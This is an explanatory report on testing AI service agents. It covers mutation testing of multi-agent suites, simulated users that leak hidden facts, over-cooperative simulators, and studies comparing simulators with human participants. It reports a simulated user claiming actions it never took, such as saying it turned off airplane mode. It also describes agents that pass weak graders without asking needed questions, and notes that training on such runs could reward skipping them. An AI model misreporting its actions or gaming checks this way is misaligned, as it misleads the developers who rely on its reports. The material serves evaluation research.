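Almost any scenario that requires an action exposes an agent that does nothing. **Mutation testing**, which software engineers have used since the 1970s, checks whether a test suite catches smaller defects. The tester makes one small harmful change to a working program, runs the suite on both the original and the changed version (the **mutant**), and records whether any test gives a different result. The **mutation score** is the share of mutants that the suite catches, usually excluding those that no test could catch.

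At the refund desk, the developer could delete the instruction to run the eligibility check. A state check would still pass this mutant on every order like Dana's. To expose it, the suite would need either a customer like Omar or a search of the trajectory.

An undetected mutant can therefore point to a missing scenario or to a weak grader, and the developer can find out which by reading its trajectories. If the agent broke the rule and passed anyway, the grader is too weak. If the agent never had occasion to break the rule, the suite lacks the scenario. (Researchers can also plant faults in finished trajectories to test a judge on its own.)

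Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the method to ten systems in which several agents share the work. The smallest ones have only two or three agents. In an airline help desk, for example, one agent receives the customer and hands the conversation to a second that answers general questions or a third that changes seats. The agent that answers questions may not change seats. The researchers defined 14 types of change, such as cutting a hand-off between two agents, giving an agent the wrong tool, lifting a restriction, or deleting an agent's instructions. They tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs. Each test ran three times, and a mutant counted as caught only if at least two of the three runs met one of these criteria:

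- **Changed coordination:** the mutant uses different tools, makes different hand-offs or runs into different blocked calls than the original.
- **Changed outcome:** the mutant takes its steps in a different order or number, or it completes a task that the original refused, or the reverse.
- **Forbidden call:** the mutant succeeds in calling a tool that the original was not allowed to use.

The study compared three test suites meant to resemble common practice. The smoke tests cover the agents that a request can reach within two hand-offs, and the tools those agents may use. For each agent, the task-success suite has one request meant to reach it and one that requires one of its tools. The random suite samples a tenth of all possible tests.

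| Suite | Changed coordination (983 mutants) | Changed outcome (1,010) | Forbidden call (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke tests | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task-success suite | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

The task-success suite caught 89 of the 177 mutants that could make a forbidden call. Ordinary requests lead an agent to a forbidden tool only by accident. If nobody asks the question-answering agent to change a seat, it will usually have no reason to try, so the missing restriction doesn't affect the test. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also built a full suite of 403 tests, 248 of which ask an agent to use a tool it is not allowed to use. This suite caught every mutant under all three criteria, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers counted a mutant only if at least one of the 403 tests could expose it.

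The smaller suites are the researchers' stand-ins, and no developer had used them, so the figures for real suites could be higher or lower. Half may also be too high for a team that looks only at task success. Catching a forbidden call requires searching the record of tool calls. The other two criteria compare the mutant's steps with the original's, so they can catch a mutant that still completes every task. A developer who saw only the pass rate would miss some of the mutants that these criteria catch.

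Chance, on the other hand, can inflate the number of mutants caught, because ordinary variation between runs can meet the criteria for changed coordination and changed outcome even when the mutation has no effect. Taking the majority of three runs reduces the problem. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that some chance catches remain but don't give a rate. Testing an unchanged copy of the agent as if it were a mutant would measure that rate.

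The three smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of the mutants in which the researchers deleted a restriction without adding a permission. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute this to agents seldom using a forbidden tool even after it becomes available. Elsewhere they write that the tool stays unavailable in these mutants, which fits the results better because none of them ever made a forbidden call. If the tool stays unavailable, deleting the restriction did little harm, and the suites weren't wrong to miss it. This problem doesn't affect the 177 mutants in the last column, each of which made a forbidden call in at least one of the 403 tests.

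Mutation testing multiplies the cost of a suite. The 14 types of change produce 35 mutants for the small airline help desk alone. Running τ-bench's airline tasks three times for each of 35 mutants would take 105 passes through the set, which would cost between about $33 and $18,900 at the prices on the Princeton leaderboard. Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduced their costs by running each mutant only on the tests connected to the part they had changed. Most developers could sensibly start with a handful of mutants based on the policy's most important rules.

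### Mutation scores for the software around the model

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, report even lower scores, but for ordinary code tests, which check whether a program works as written. An agent consists of a language model and conventional software that stores the agent's memory, reads the model's output and carries out its tool calls. In ten popular open-source agents, the researchers altered the code that depends on the model's output, then ran the developers' own tests. The scores therefore can't be compared with those of a suite with simulated customers.

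The tests caught 33.6% of the mutants on average, ranging from 3.58% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 70.94% for Kimi Code, a programming agent. Much of the shortfall arose because the average test suite ran only 44% of the lines in question. But Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of those lines and still missed 29% of the mutants. A test can run a line of code without checking the result, just as a coverage table can list a scenario that has no grader able to detect the failure.

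### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

For conventional programs, there is decent evidence that mutation scores reflect how well test suites detect real faults, at least well enough to rank the suites. Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which found the mutation score a useful proxy for the ability to detect real faults. Xiong and colleagues provide some support from agent software. They built a tool that writes additional code tests, and it raised mutation scores by 70% more than the best competing tool did. On 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, the new tool's tests detected 43 and the best competitor's detected 2. The mutation scores ranked the two tools correctly but gave little idea of the gap in real bugs detected, and even the better tool's tests missed more than four-fifths of those bugs.

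It is less clear that this carries over to an agent's behaviour. Mutants change the parts that a developer can edit, such as permissions, hand-offs and instructions. A real agent may have all of these right and still refund Omar because he sounded upset. Mutants also tend to fail every time, so one run of a suitable scenario is enough to expose a mutant that always skips the eligibility check. A real agent might skip the check in only 10% of runs. The developer would then need about 30 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it happen once, so a suite that catches every mutant could easily miss this agent.

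It is also unclear how realistic the tool faults are. Rabanser and colleagues describe their seven fault types as common failures in production but cite no incident data for the percentages. Mazumder and Lia wrote all their stale-data and wrong-answer scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. They inject one fault at a time, but in a real outage several tools may fail together and stay down for an hour.

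These doubts apply mainly to good results. An agent that invents a delivery date after a timeout has a defect whether timeouts make up 30% of real faults or 3%. If a suite passes an agent that refunds expired orders, the developer knows the suite can miss a harmful agent. A high robustness or mutation score is much harder to interpret, because it depends on which faults someone thought to include.

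Developers who have had incidents can use real faults instead. They can restore the version of the instructions that once led an agent to refund the wrong customer, or replay the malformed response that a payment service sent during an outage, and check whether the suite now fails the agent. Xiong and colleagues did the equivalent with the 250 old bugs. To do this, teams need to keep the faulty version after they repair it.

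## Simulated users who give away or invent information

A scenario such as Omar's expired order can expose a careless agent only if the simulated user doesn't give the purchase date until the agent asks for it.

### Why the information slips out

In most designs, the simulated user's prompt includes the brief with Omar's private facts. In some tests, the brief also contains the answer that the agent should find. A language model produces each message from everything in its prompt, so the date can influence any message, and the instruction to withhold it has to keep the model from revealing it in every message until the agent asks.

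Training probably also makes simulated customers give away too much. Developers train most of these models as assistants, which should give complete answers without making people ask twice. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, argue that the usual training rewards direct answers and discourages clarifying questions. They analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked essential information, yet the models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. A model trained to answer fully would, when playing a customer, supply everything at once. This helps an agent most if it rarely asks for missing information.

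A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the agent can complete a task only if it learns one hidden fact. Let v be the share of runs in which the simulated user volunteers the fact, and a the share of the other runs in which the agent asks for it or looks it up. Then

pass rate = v + (1 − v)a

An agent with a = 40% scores 40% if the user always waits for the question, and 70% if the user volunteers the fact half the time. An agent with a = 95% gains much less, rising from 95% to 97.5%. The talkative user therefore halves the gap between the two agents, from 55 points to 27.5.

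### Leaked titles in film recommendation tests

Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found this fault in iEvaLM, a test of programs that recommend films through conversation. A language model played a viewer, and its prompt named the film that the recommender had to find. Sometimes the simulated viewer told the recommender the title. In other cases, the title already appeared in the human conversation that the test used as its starting point.

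Two of the recommenders scored almost the same on ReDial, a collection of conversations. The specialised system UniCRS ranked the right film first in 21.9% of cases, and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) did so in 22.0%. Zhu and colleagues then built a simulated viewer whose prompt described the film's attributes but left out the title until the recommender had found it. With this viewer, UniCRS fell to 7.3% and ChatGPT to 20.9%.

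The new viewer also had separate prompts for small talk, questions and recommendations, so the missing title may not explain the whole drop. But a second calculation points to the leak. When the researchers excluded successes that came after the original viewer leaked the title, UniCRS's score dropped to 8.1%, close to its score with the new viewer. The same exclusion lowered ChatGPT's score to 14.9%, which is probably too low, because ChatGPT would have found some of those films without the hint.

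Leaving the target film's title out of the prompt didn't stop every leak. A simulated viewer describing its taste might list a favourite director's best films, and one of them could be the target. A better simulated user also can't remove leaks that are already in the starting conversations. According to *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026), the correct film already appears in the conversation in 11.83% of test turns.

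Later papers remove more information from the simulated user's prompt. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) has a model summarise up to five titles from a person's viewing history as a taste, such as a liking for crime dramas with moral ambiguity, without naming any film. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) proposes simulated users with no target film. These users can't reveal a target, but the developer needs another way to decide whether a recommendation was right.

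A refund-desk test can use only part of this. Omar's brief doesn't need to state that his order is ineligible, but it does need to include the purchase date if the test is to show whether the agent asks for it.

### Seven simulated users and one agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well simulated users keep to briefs of this kind. It used 375 tasks from the current τ-bench family, covering telecom, airline, retail and banking. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and seven other models each played the user.

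For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria from the brief and the general instructions for simulated users. Those instructions tell the users to wait until the agent asks for a specific piece of information before giving it. Each criterion had to quote the passage it was based on and concern only the user's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then applied them to the runs without knowing which model had played the user. The final set has 2,141 criteria, an average of 5.7 per task.

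A run with m applicable criteria gets the score

f = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if the user met that criterion and 0 if not. The **User Fidelity Score** is the average of f over all runs, so it gives the share of runs in which the user met every criterion. This is a strict measure. A user that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 75%.

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | User fidelity | Cost of the user per run |
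|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The same agent's average success rate varied by 15.2 points. In retail, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 114 tasks.

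A high success rate did not mean that the simulated user had followed its instructions. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B as the user than with Gemma-31B, although Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions far more often. More expensive models did not always follow instructions better either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much per run as Gemma-31B and followed them less closely.

Across all seven simulated users, the user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. The agent might have succeeded in many of those runs with a faithful user, so this figure is not the rate of false passes. But a developer can't assume that the agent would have passed without the breaches.

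### What an early answer saves the agent

Premature disclosure was the most common breach, with 480 cases. In one telecom run, the simulated customer opened by giving a name and phone number that the agent hadn't asked for: "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

Jain and Sandhu compared the pass rates of runs with and without each kind of breach, separately for each user model and domain. When the user departed from its goal, for instance by stopping too soon or accepting an outcome that the brief ruled out, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 points lower on average, though there were only 134 such cases. When the user disclosed information prematurely, the pass rate was 4.3 points lower on average, but 3.3 points higher in the median comparison. A developer who tracked the pass rate would therefore probably notice users giving up early, but not premature disclosure.

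In successful runs with premature disclosure, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions than in other successful runs. The difference was in the same direction for all seven users. The agent earned the same score for gathering less information. In John Smith's case, it didn't have to ask who was calling, so the pass doesn't show that it would have asked.

The figure of 1.06 calls comes from comparing runs in which Jain and Sandhu did not control whether the simulated user disclosed a fact. Users may have disclosed more in tasks that needed fewer calls anyway. The results agree across seven users, so the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain.

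Developers also use simulated users to train agents, rewarding the runs that succeed. If a simulated user gives away information the agent should have asked for, developers would reward runs in which the agent never asked for it. Jain and Sandhu raise this risk but did not train an agent to measure it.

Premature disclosure can raise the pass rate. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each of which requires information or approval from the user. An agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of them. Its success rate rose to 78.1% when the researchers put all the user's hidden knowledge into its prompt, and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything.

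The difference is probably whether the agent can act without the missing fact. A telecom agent can hardly open John Smith's account without some identifying detail, so a strong model will ask for one. In AppWorld-UL, an agent that has to attach a workout note to an email finds two such notes and can pick one without asking. Omar's refund is like the second case because the payment tool works whether or not the agent knows the purchase date. If the simulated user gives the date away, an agent that would otherwise have failed can pass.

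Jain and Sandhu count volunteered details as a fault because they measure whether the simulated user followed its brief. They make no claim about realism, and real customers do sometimes open with their name and number. A developer who wants to include such customers can write two versions of Omar, one who mentions the date unprompted and one who waits to be asked, and report their pass rates separately. If the model instead volunteers the date in some runs and not others, the suite mixes both kinds of customer in unknown proportions.

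### Invented actions and results

A simulated user that doesn't give away information may still make things up. Jain and Sandhu found that scores on the disclosure criteria were almost unrelated to scores on the other criteria. When they left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last.

Gemma-26B gave the clearest examples of invented information. In one telecom run, it wrote that it was turning off airplane mode and had waited a moment, but it never called the tool that changes the setting. The mock phone stayed in airplane mode, yet the run counted as a success. In another run, it said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

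Both replies are plausible because customers on support calls usually do what the agent asks and the repair usually works. A language model can easily write such a reply without making the tool call that would make it true.

When a simulated user invents information, an agent can wrongly fail or wrongly pass. An agent told that airplane mode is off when it is on may look for the problem elsewhere and fail through no fault of its own. If the user invents a success, the agent may stop too early, and a grader that reads only messages could count the unsolved problem as solved. A check of the phone's state catches this only if it covers the part the user misreported.

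The study's own judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also missed some invented actions. Jain and Sandhu used a program to compare the user's tool calls in 658 telecom runs with the changes that the task required the user to make. A required action was missing in 54 runs. The judge had still passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them, and in 20 runs it had passed the user on a criterion directly relevant to the missing action. Counting these omissions would change the telecom fidelity scores by 0.9 to 7 points, depending on the model, but wouldn't change the models' ranking.

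The study has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, so a misreading of a brief could affect both steps. One researcher checked ten tasks from start to finish and 50 more criteria or judgments, but nobody repeated the check independently. Each simulated user attempted each task only once, with a single agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash's 1.9-point lead over Gemma-31B in fidelity could therefore be chance, but the 25-point gap between Gemma-31B and GPT-5.4 mini is too large for that.

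### Users who reveal only what the agent asks for

The easiest remedy is a firmer instruction, but the simulated users in UserProxyBench already had an explicit one and often ignored it. The strictest alternative is to write the user's messages in advance. According to Chen and colleagues, BFCL v3, a 2024 test of tool use, does this and sends the requests step by step. A scripted user can't reveal a fact too early or make up a false report, but it also can't answer the agent's questions, so the test can't show whether the agent would have asked the right one.

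AppWorld-UL lets the simulated user choose its own wording but limits what information it can give. The researchers started with tasks that an agent could complete alone, then removed or changed something. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The missing information is put into a list of question-and-answer pairs. In this task, the agent's part of the pair is a report that the address is wrong, and the user's reply is the correct address. Each time the agent writes, the model playing the user first decides whether the message matches a pair on the list. If it does, the model gives that answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself.

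This restriction seems to work. Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong. They also tried three models as the user, and the agent's success rate stayed between 39.2% and 44.5%. That range is much narrower than in UserProxyBench, but all three were GPT models, so the comparison makes AppWorld-UL look somewhat better than it should.

The list also lets a program check whether the agent asked every necessary question. The main AppWorld-UL score requires both these questions and a correct result, so an agent that guessed the right note would not get credit. In Omar's case, the developer could require the agent to ask for the purchase date or look it up before deciding.

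The drawback is that the simulated customer has no information beyond the list. If the agent asks a sensible question that the researchers didn't foresee, a real person would usually have an answer, but the simulated customer tells the agent to decide. It never volunteers a useful detail or interrupts when the agent is heading the wrong way. Preparing the lists is also slow, and the researchers took about six hours to design, build and check each altered task.

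VagueBench, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues built from real requests to an assistant, applies a similar rule to ordinary chat. It shortens a complete request, such as one for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, to "Help me work on this article". The simulated user reveals each removed detail only in reply to a question that matches it in meaning, and gives an uninformative answer to irrelevant or repeated questions.

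The rule makes it possible to count how many hidden units the model recovers per question. But people often answer a narrow question with two or three related facts, and most would repeat an answer if asked again. A model also scores higher if it packs many questions into one message, which a customer might find tiresome.

In both AppWorld-UL and VagueBench, the simulated user is given the hidden facts and has to judge which question matches which fact. A developer could instead keep the facts in a separate program that adds each one to the user's prompt only after the agent asks a matching question. That would make an early leak much less likely, but the simulated user couldn't mention its purchase date, for example, until asked, even where any person would.

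### Checking the request before the conversation starts

Disclosure rules don't help if the opening request already gives the answer away. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent remembers about a person after a series of ordinary conversations, using 50 simulated users with 31 hidden facts each. To avoid giving a fact away, every task asks for help with a subject close to it without stating it. A second model, which sees only the task statement, then rejects or rewrites any task from which it can infer the fact.

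At the refund desk, this check would reject a version of Omar's scenario in which his first message mentions the 45 days. It would miss a mention in his second message, because the conversation isn't part of its input. It also removes requests in which people state their situation plainly, as many do, so the remaining requests are less direct on average than real ones.

Ma and colleagues also check for simulated users who withhold too much. When the agent's memory lacks a fact, another model reads the conversation to find out why. One possible verdict is that the agent never approached the subject. Another is "simulator too strict", meaning that the subject came up but the user didn't elaborate. A developer who tightens the disclosure rules should look for such cases, because an agent could otherwise fail for not learning something the user wouldn't tell it.

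An agent can find some hidden information without asking the user. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scatters over 2,000 preferences of 56 invented people through earlier conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews. The agent has to work out from these, for example, that someone avoids spicy food, and in some tasks it must also notice what information is missing and get it from the user or the environment. The simulated user can then make a short, natural request without revealing the preference, but would still spoil the task by stating it outright.

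### Disclosure that depends on the agent's conduct

Under all these rules, the simulated user answers if the agent asks the right question. Real people also decide what to reveal based on how they are treated, especially on personal subjects. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, therefore uses a disclosure gate, a hidden state that opens or closes depending on the agent's behaviour. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set out the gate's rules in full in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*.

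The gate has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. At levels 0 and 1 the user may share only surface facts, at levels 2 and 3 also feelings, and at level 4 its deepest worries. Permission doesn't oblige the user to share anything. After each message from the agent, a model classifies the agent's behaviour and a program updates the level:

- Naming the user's feeling accurately raises the level to 2.
- Keeping this up raises it to 3, and receiving a confided feeling well raises it to 4. The agent can't skip a level on the way.
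- Lecturing the user or touching a sore point lowers the level by one and makes the user guarded about the subject.
- A bland reply lowers the level to 1 if it was higher.

Liu and colleagues used these rules to generate conversations for training their simulated users. They then compared how often the same persona revealed more than surface facts to a considerate agent and to one that provoked it. In English, the difference was only 14 percentage points for a large model without this training, so the agent's conduct hardly mattered. After training, the difference was 68 points.

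Removing the explanations of each persona's gates from the training data moved some of the 12 companion systems by as many as three places in the ranking, while rerunning the original simulated user with a new random seed moved them by one place at most. Removing the explanations didn't detectably change the systems' scores, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed this effect too. When the researchers instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, the ranking changed little, but every system's score rose, by 0.521 points, and conversations reached the deepest material much more often.

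These comparisons show that the gate affects the ranking but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, not which ranking is right. Some of the rules also seem unlike human behaviour. At level 4, a bland reply sets the agent back three levels, while a lecture sets it back only one. In real conversations, people shared deep material more often after the agent had met a gate's conditions, but the gate didn't reliably predict how much they revealed overall. The labels for the agent's behaviour are also not very reliable, with an agreement of only 0.427 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

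Liu and colleagues only sketch uses outside companionship and haven't tested them. A customer doesn't need to feel safe before reading out an order number, so a refund desk would need a much simpler gate. Omar might give the date whenever the agent asks, but explain why he waited 45 days only if the agent says why it needs to know. A model would still have to judge the agent's explanation, and if it judged wrongly, Omar could withhold information that the agent had properly requested.

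## Simulated users who are easier to serve than people

A simulated customer can be easier to serve than a real one even if it doesn't give the purchase date until the agent asks. It may repeat its order number three times without complaint, thank the agent for a refund the agent never issued, or praise a conversation that most people would have found tiresome.

### Collusion without intent

**Collusion** between an agent and a simulated user means that two language models with similar training cooperate easily, so the agent succeeds more often, or gets better ratings, than it would with people. The term doesn't imply a secret agreement here, as it usually does.

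Developers train most language models to be agreeable, and according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), simulated users inherit this tendency. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites earlier findings that such models, unlike people, write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages when they play users. These messages are probably the easiest for another language model to act on.

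The model playing Dana at the refund desk could be too patient with errors. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong order twice. The simulated Dana apologises for the confusion and gives the order number again, the agent finds the kettle on its third attempt, and the database ends with one $54 refund. The run passes, although a real customer might have closed the chat after the second mistake.

Dana could also accept unfinished work. If the agent promises to process the refund shortly and she thanks it and leaves, the refund has not been made. A state check fails this run, so an undemanding user can lower the score under that grader. Such a user raises the pass rate only if the grader relies on the user's opinion or the agent's closing message.

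Finally, a simulated user like Dana could be kinder to one agent than to another. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this agent favoritism, in which the simulated user excuses one agent's errors, accepts its imperfect work and gives it warmer feedback. A developer comparing two agents would then see a difference unrelated to their quality.

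### Replacing the simulated user with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people on all 165 of τ-bench's original tasks. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read a customer's brief, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 until the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey. The researchers collected three of these conversations for each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

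They compared the users' messages on four measures of behaviour:

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, very short messages, dashes | GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, people in 15.3% |
| Information pattern | Words in the first two messages, identifiers such as order numbers | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers per message, people 2.6 |
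| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, objections | GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, people in 7.3% |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, people in 8.4% |

For each count, let M be the model's value and H the value for people. The similarity between them is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

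which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's politeness gets 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of only 7. Averaging the similarities within each measure produces four scores, D1 to D4.

Two more components concern results. For the calibration error (ECE), the researchers group tasks by difficulty, take the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people in each group, and average the gaps without regard to their direction. The rating error (MAE) is the average difference between a model's survey answers and people's answers about the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The **User-Sim Index** is the average of all six:

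USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of human participants, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.9 in the paper's main table and 92.7 in its appendix. Newer and stronger models did not reliably do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.

The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the simulator is easy to serve. The similarity formula penalises a simulated user for being ruder than people as well as for being more polite. It also penalises harmless habits. In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages and people in 1.7% of theirs, a difference that is unlikely to have made the agent's job easier. Small differences between simulators' scores also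 mean little, because the two tables give different calibration errors. GPT-4o mini's error is 0.382 in one and 0.123 in the other, which changes its index from 67.8 to 72.1.

The agent's success rate is better evidence of how easy simulated users are to serve. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, and its highest rate was 77.8%. A company that relied on that simulator would have overestimated the agent's success rate by 14 percentage points. The agent did worse with four models that developers had trained specifically to play roles or imitate people than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated briefs, which fits their low scores on the index.

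Simulated users are easier to serve partly because they give details before the agent needs them. In one task, a person returning an air purifier took eight turns and the simulated customer took three. Simulated users' patience seems to contribute too. When an agent kept bringing up the wrong booking for a trip from New York to Chicago, the participant refused to confirm any changes and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the trip, and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a different booking. The study doesn't show how much patience alone adds to the pass rate, because the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern and the error-reaction measure counts words in all of the user's messages, not just those that follow an agent's mistake.

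### Generous ratings and strict verdicts

Simulated users were also too lenient in their survey answers. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's. It rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's width for how human-like it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again.

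But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The participants were quite lenient, and rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's state check. Some of those verdicts may be right, since a task can have a good outcome that the annotator didn't foresee, but a customer can't see the database to check. The comparison with GPT-5.1 gives little evidence that simulated users accept unfinished work more readily than people do. A developer can't rely on the user's verdict alone, whether the user is human or simulated, to know whether the agent did the job.

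The agent might do worse than 63.6% with ordinary customers. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, and nearly nine in ten spoke English as their first language. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant had not followed the brief or had answered the survey carelessly. This filter makes the comparison fairer, but it removes some of the confusion that a real help desk has to deal with.

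### The same agent in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked who the simulated user resembles and on which tasks. They used τ-bench's retail domain and kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Before involving any people, they ran all 115 tasks three times with each of four models as the user:

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
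| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Changing only the simulated user changed the same agent's score by almost nine points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen the tasks in training, so the score with it as the simulated user could reflect memorized tasks as well as a user who is easier to serve.

The researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. They then recruited nine groups of participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and one had 22. Each person attempted four tasks.

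Because of how the tasks were chosen, the agent's average success rate with the simulated user is 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the simulator looks fairly accurate on average, but it was less accurate at individual levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The calibration error averaged 15.1 points across all six levels. Participants outside the United States also did worse than the simulator predicted on the two easiest levels. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average, which is why *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce which conversations fail, and how, as well as the overall rate.

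Some of the understatement on hard tasks is probably an artefact of using the same five runs to select the tasks and to measure simulated success. A task on which the agent really succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row in 0.7⁵, or 17%, of cases, so the bottom level probably includes tasks that had bad luck. Any new set of runs would have gone better, with or without people. The overstatement at the 60% level is harder to explain this way. Since the average retail task succeeded 67.8% of the time, luck should have pushed new results up slightly, but they fell by 21 points. However, that level has only three tasks.

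The simulator fitted some groups of people better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in all four countries:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
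| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The differences between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups is better supported. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from the group of 22. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to wording alone, but one simulated customer with one success rate can't represent both groups.

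### When the person makes the mistake

Part of the gap between people and simulators comes from users' mistakes rather than weaknesses in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or following only some of them.

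A participant who overlooks a line in the brief may ask for the wrong lamp and get it, and the agent then fails the state check because the expected database comes from the brief. A real customer has no brief to misread. She can still quote the wrong order number or forget half of what she wanted, but a shop that sends the lamp she asks for has served her correctly. Studies in which people play roles therefore probably exaggerate some of the difficulty of serving real customers. The filter in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* should reduce this problem, and it may be one reason why success with people was higher in that study, along with a stronger agent and a different selection of tasks.

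Agents still have to cope with human error. A good agent would catch some mistakes by reading the order back to the customer before changing it. A simulated user that follows its brief precisely gives the agent little reason to check, and an agent that never checks scores just as well.

### Four kinds of difficult customer

Developers can also make the simulated user less cooperative on purpose. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew four behaviours from marketing research and records of real conversations with chatbots:

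- **Unavailable services:** the user asks for something the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat when the booking tool can't choose seats. A model adds three such requests to each brief.
- **Digressions:** the user chats about personal interests or asks unrelated questions, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** the user gets angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The chance of an outburst rises with each occasion, and after the first one the user stays cynical.
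- **Incomplete messages:** the user writes something as short as "Book train, 2", or sends a message that breaks off in the middle.

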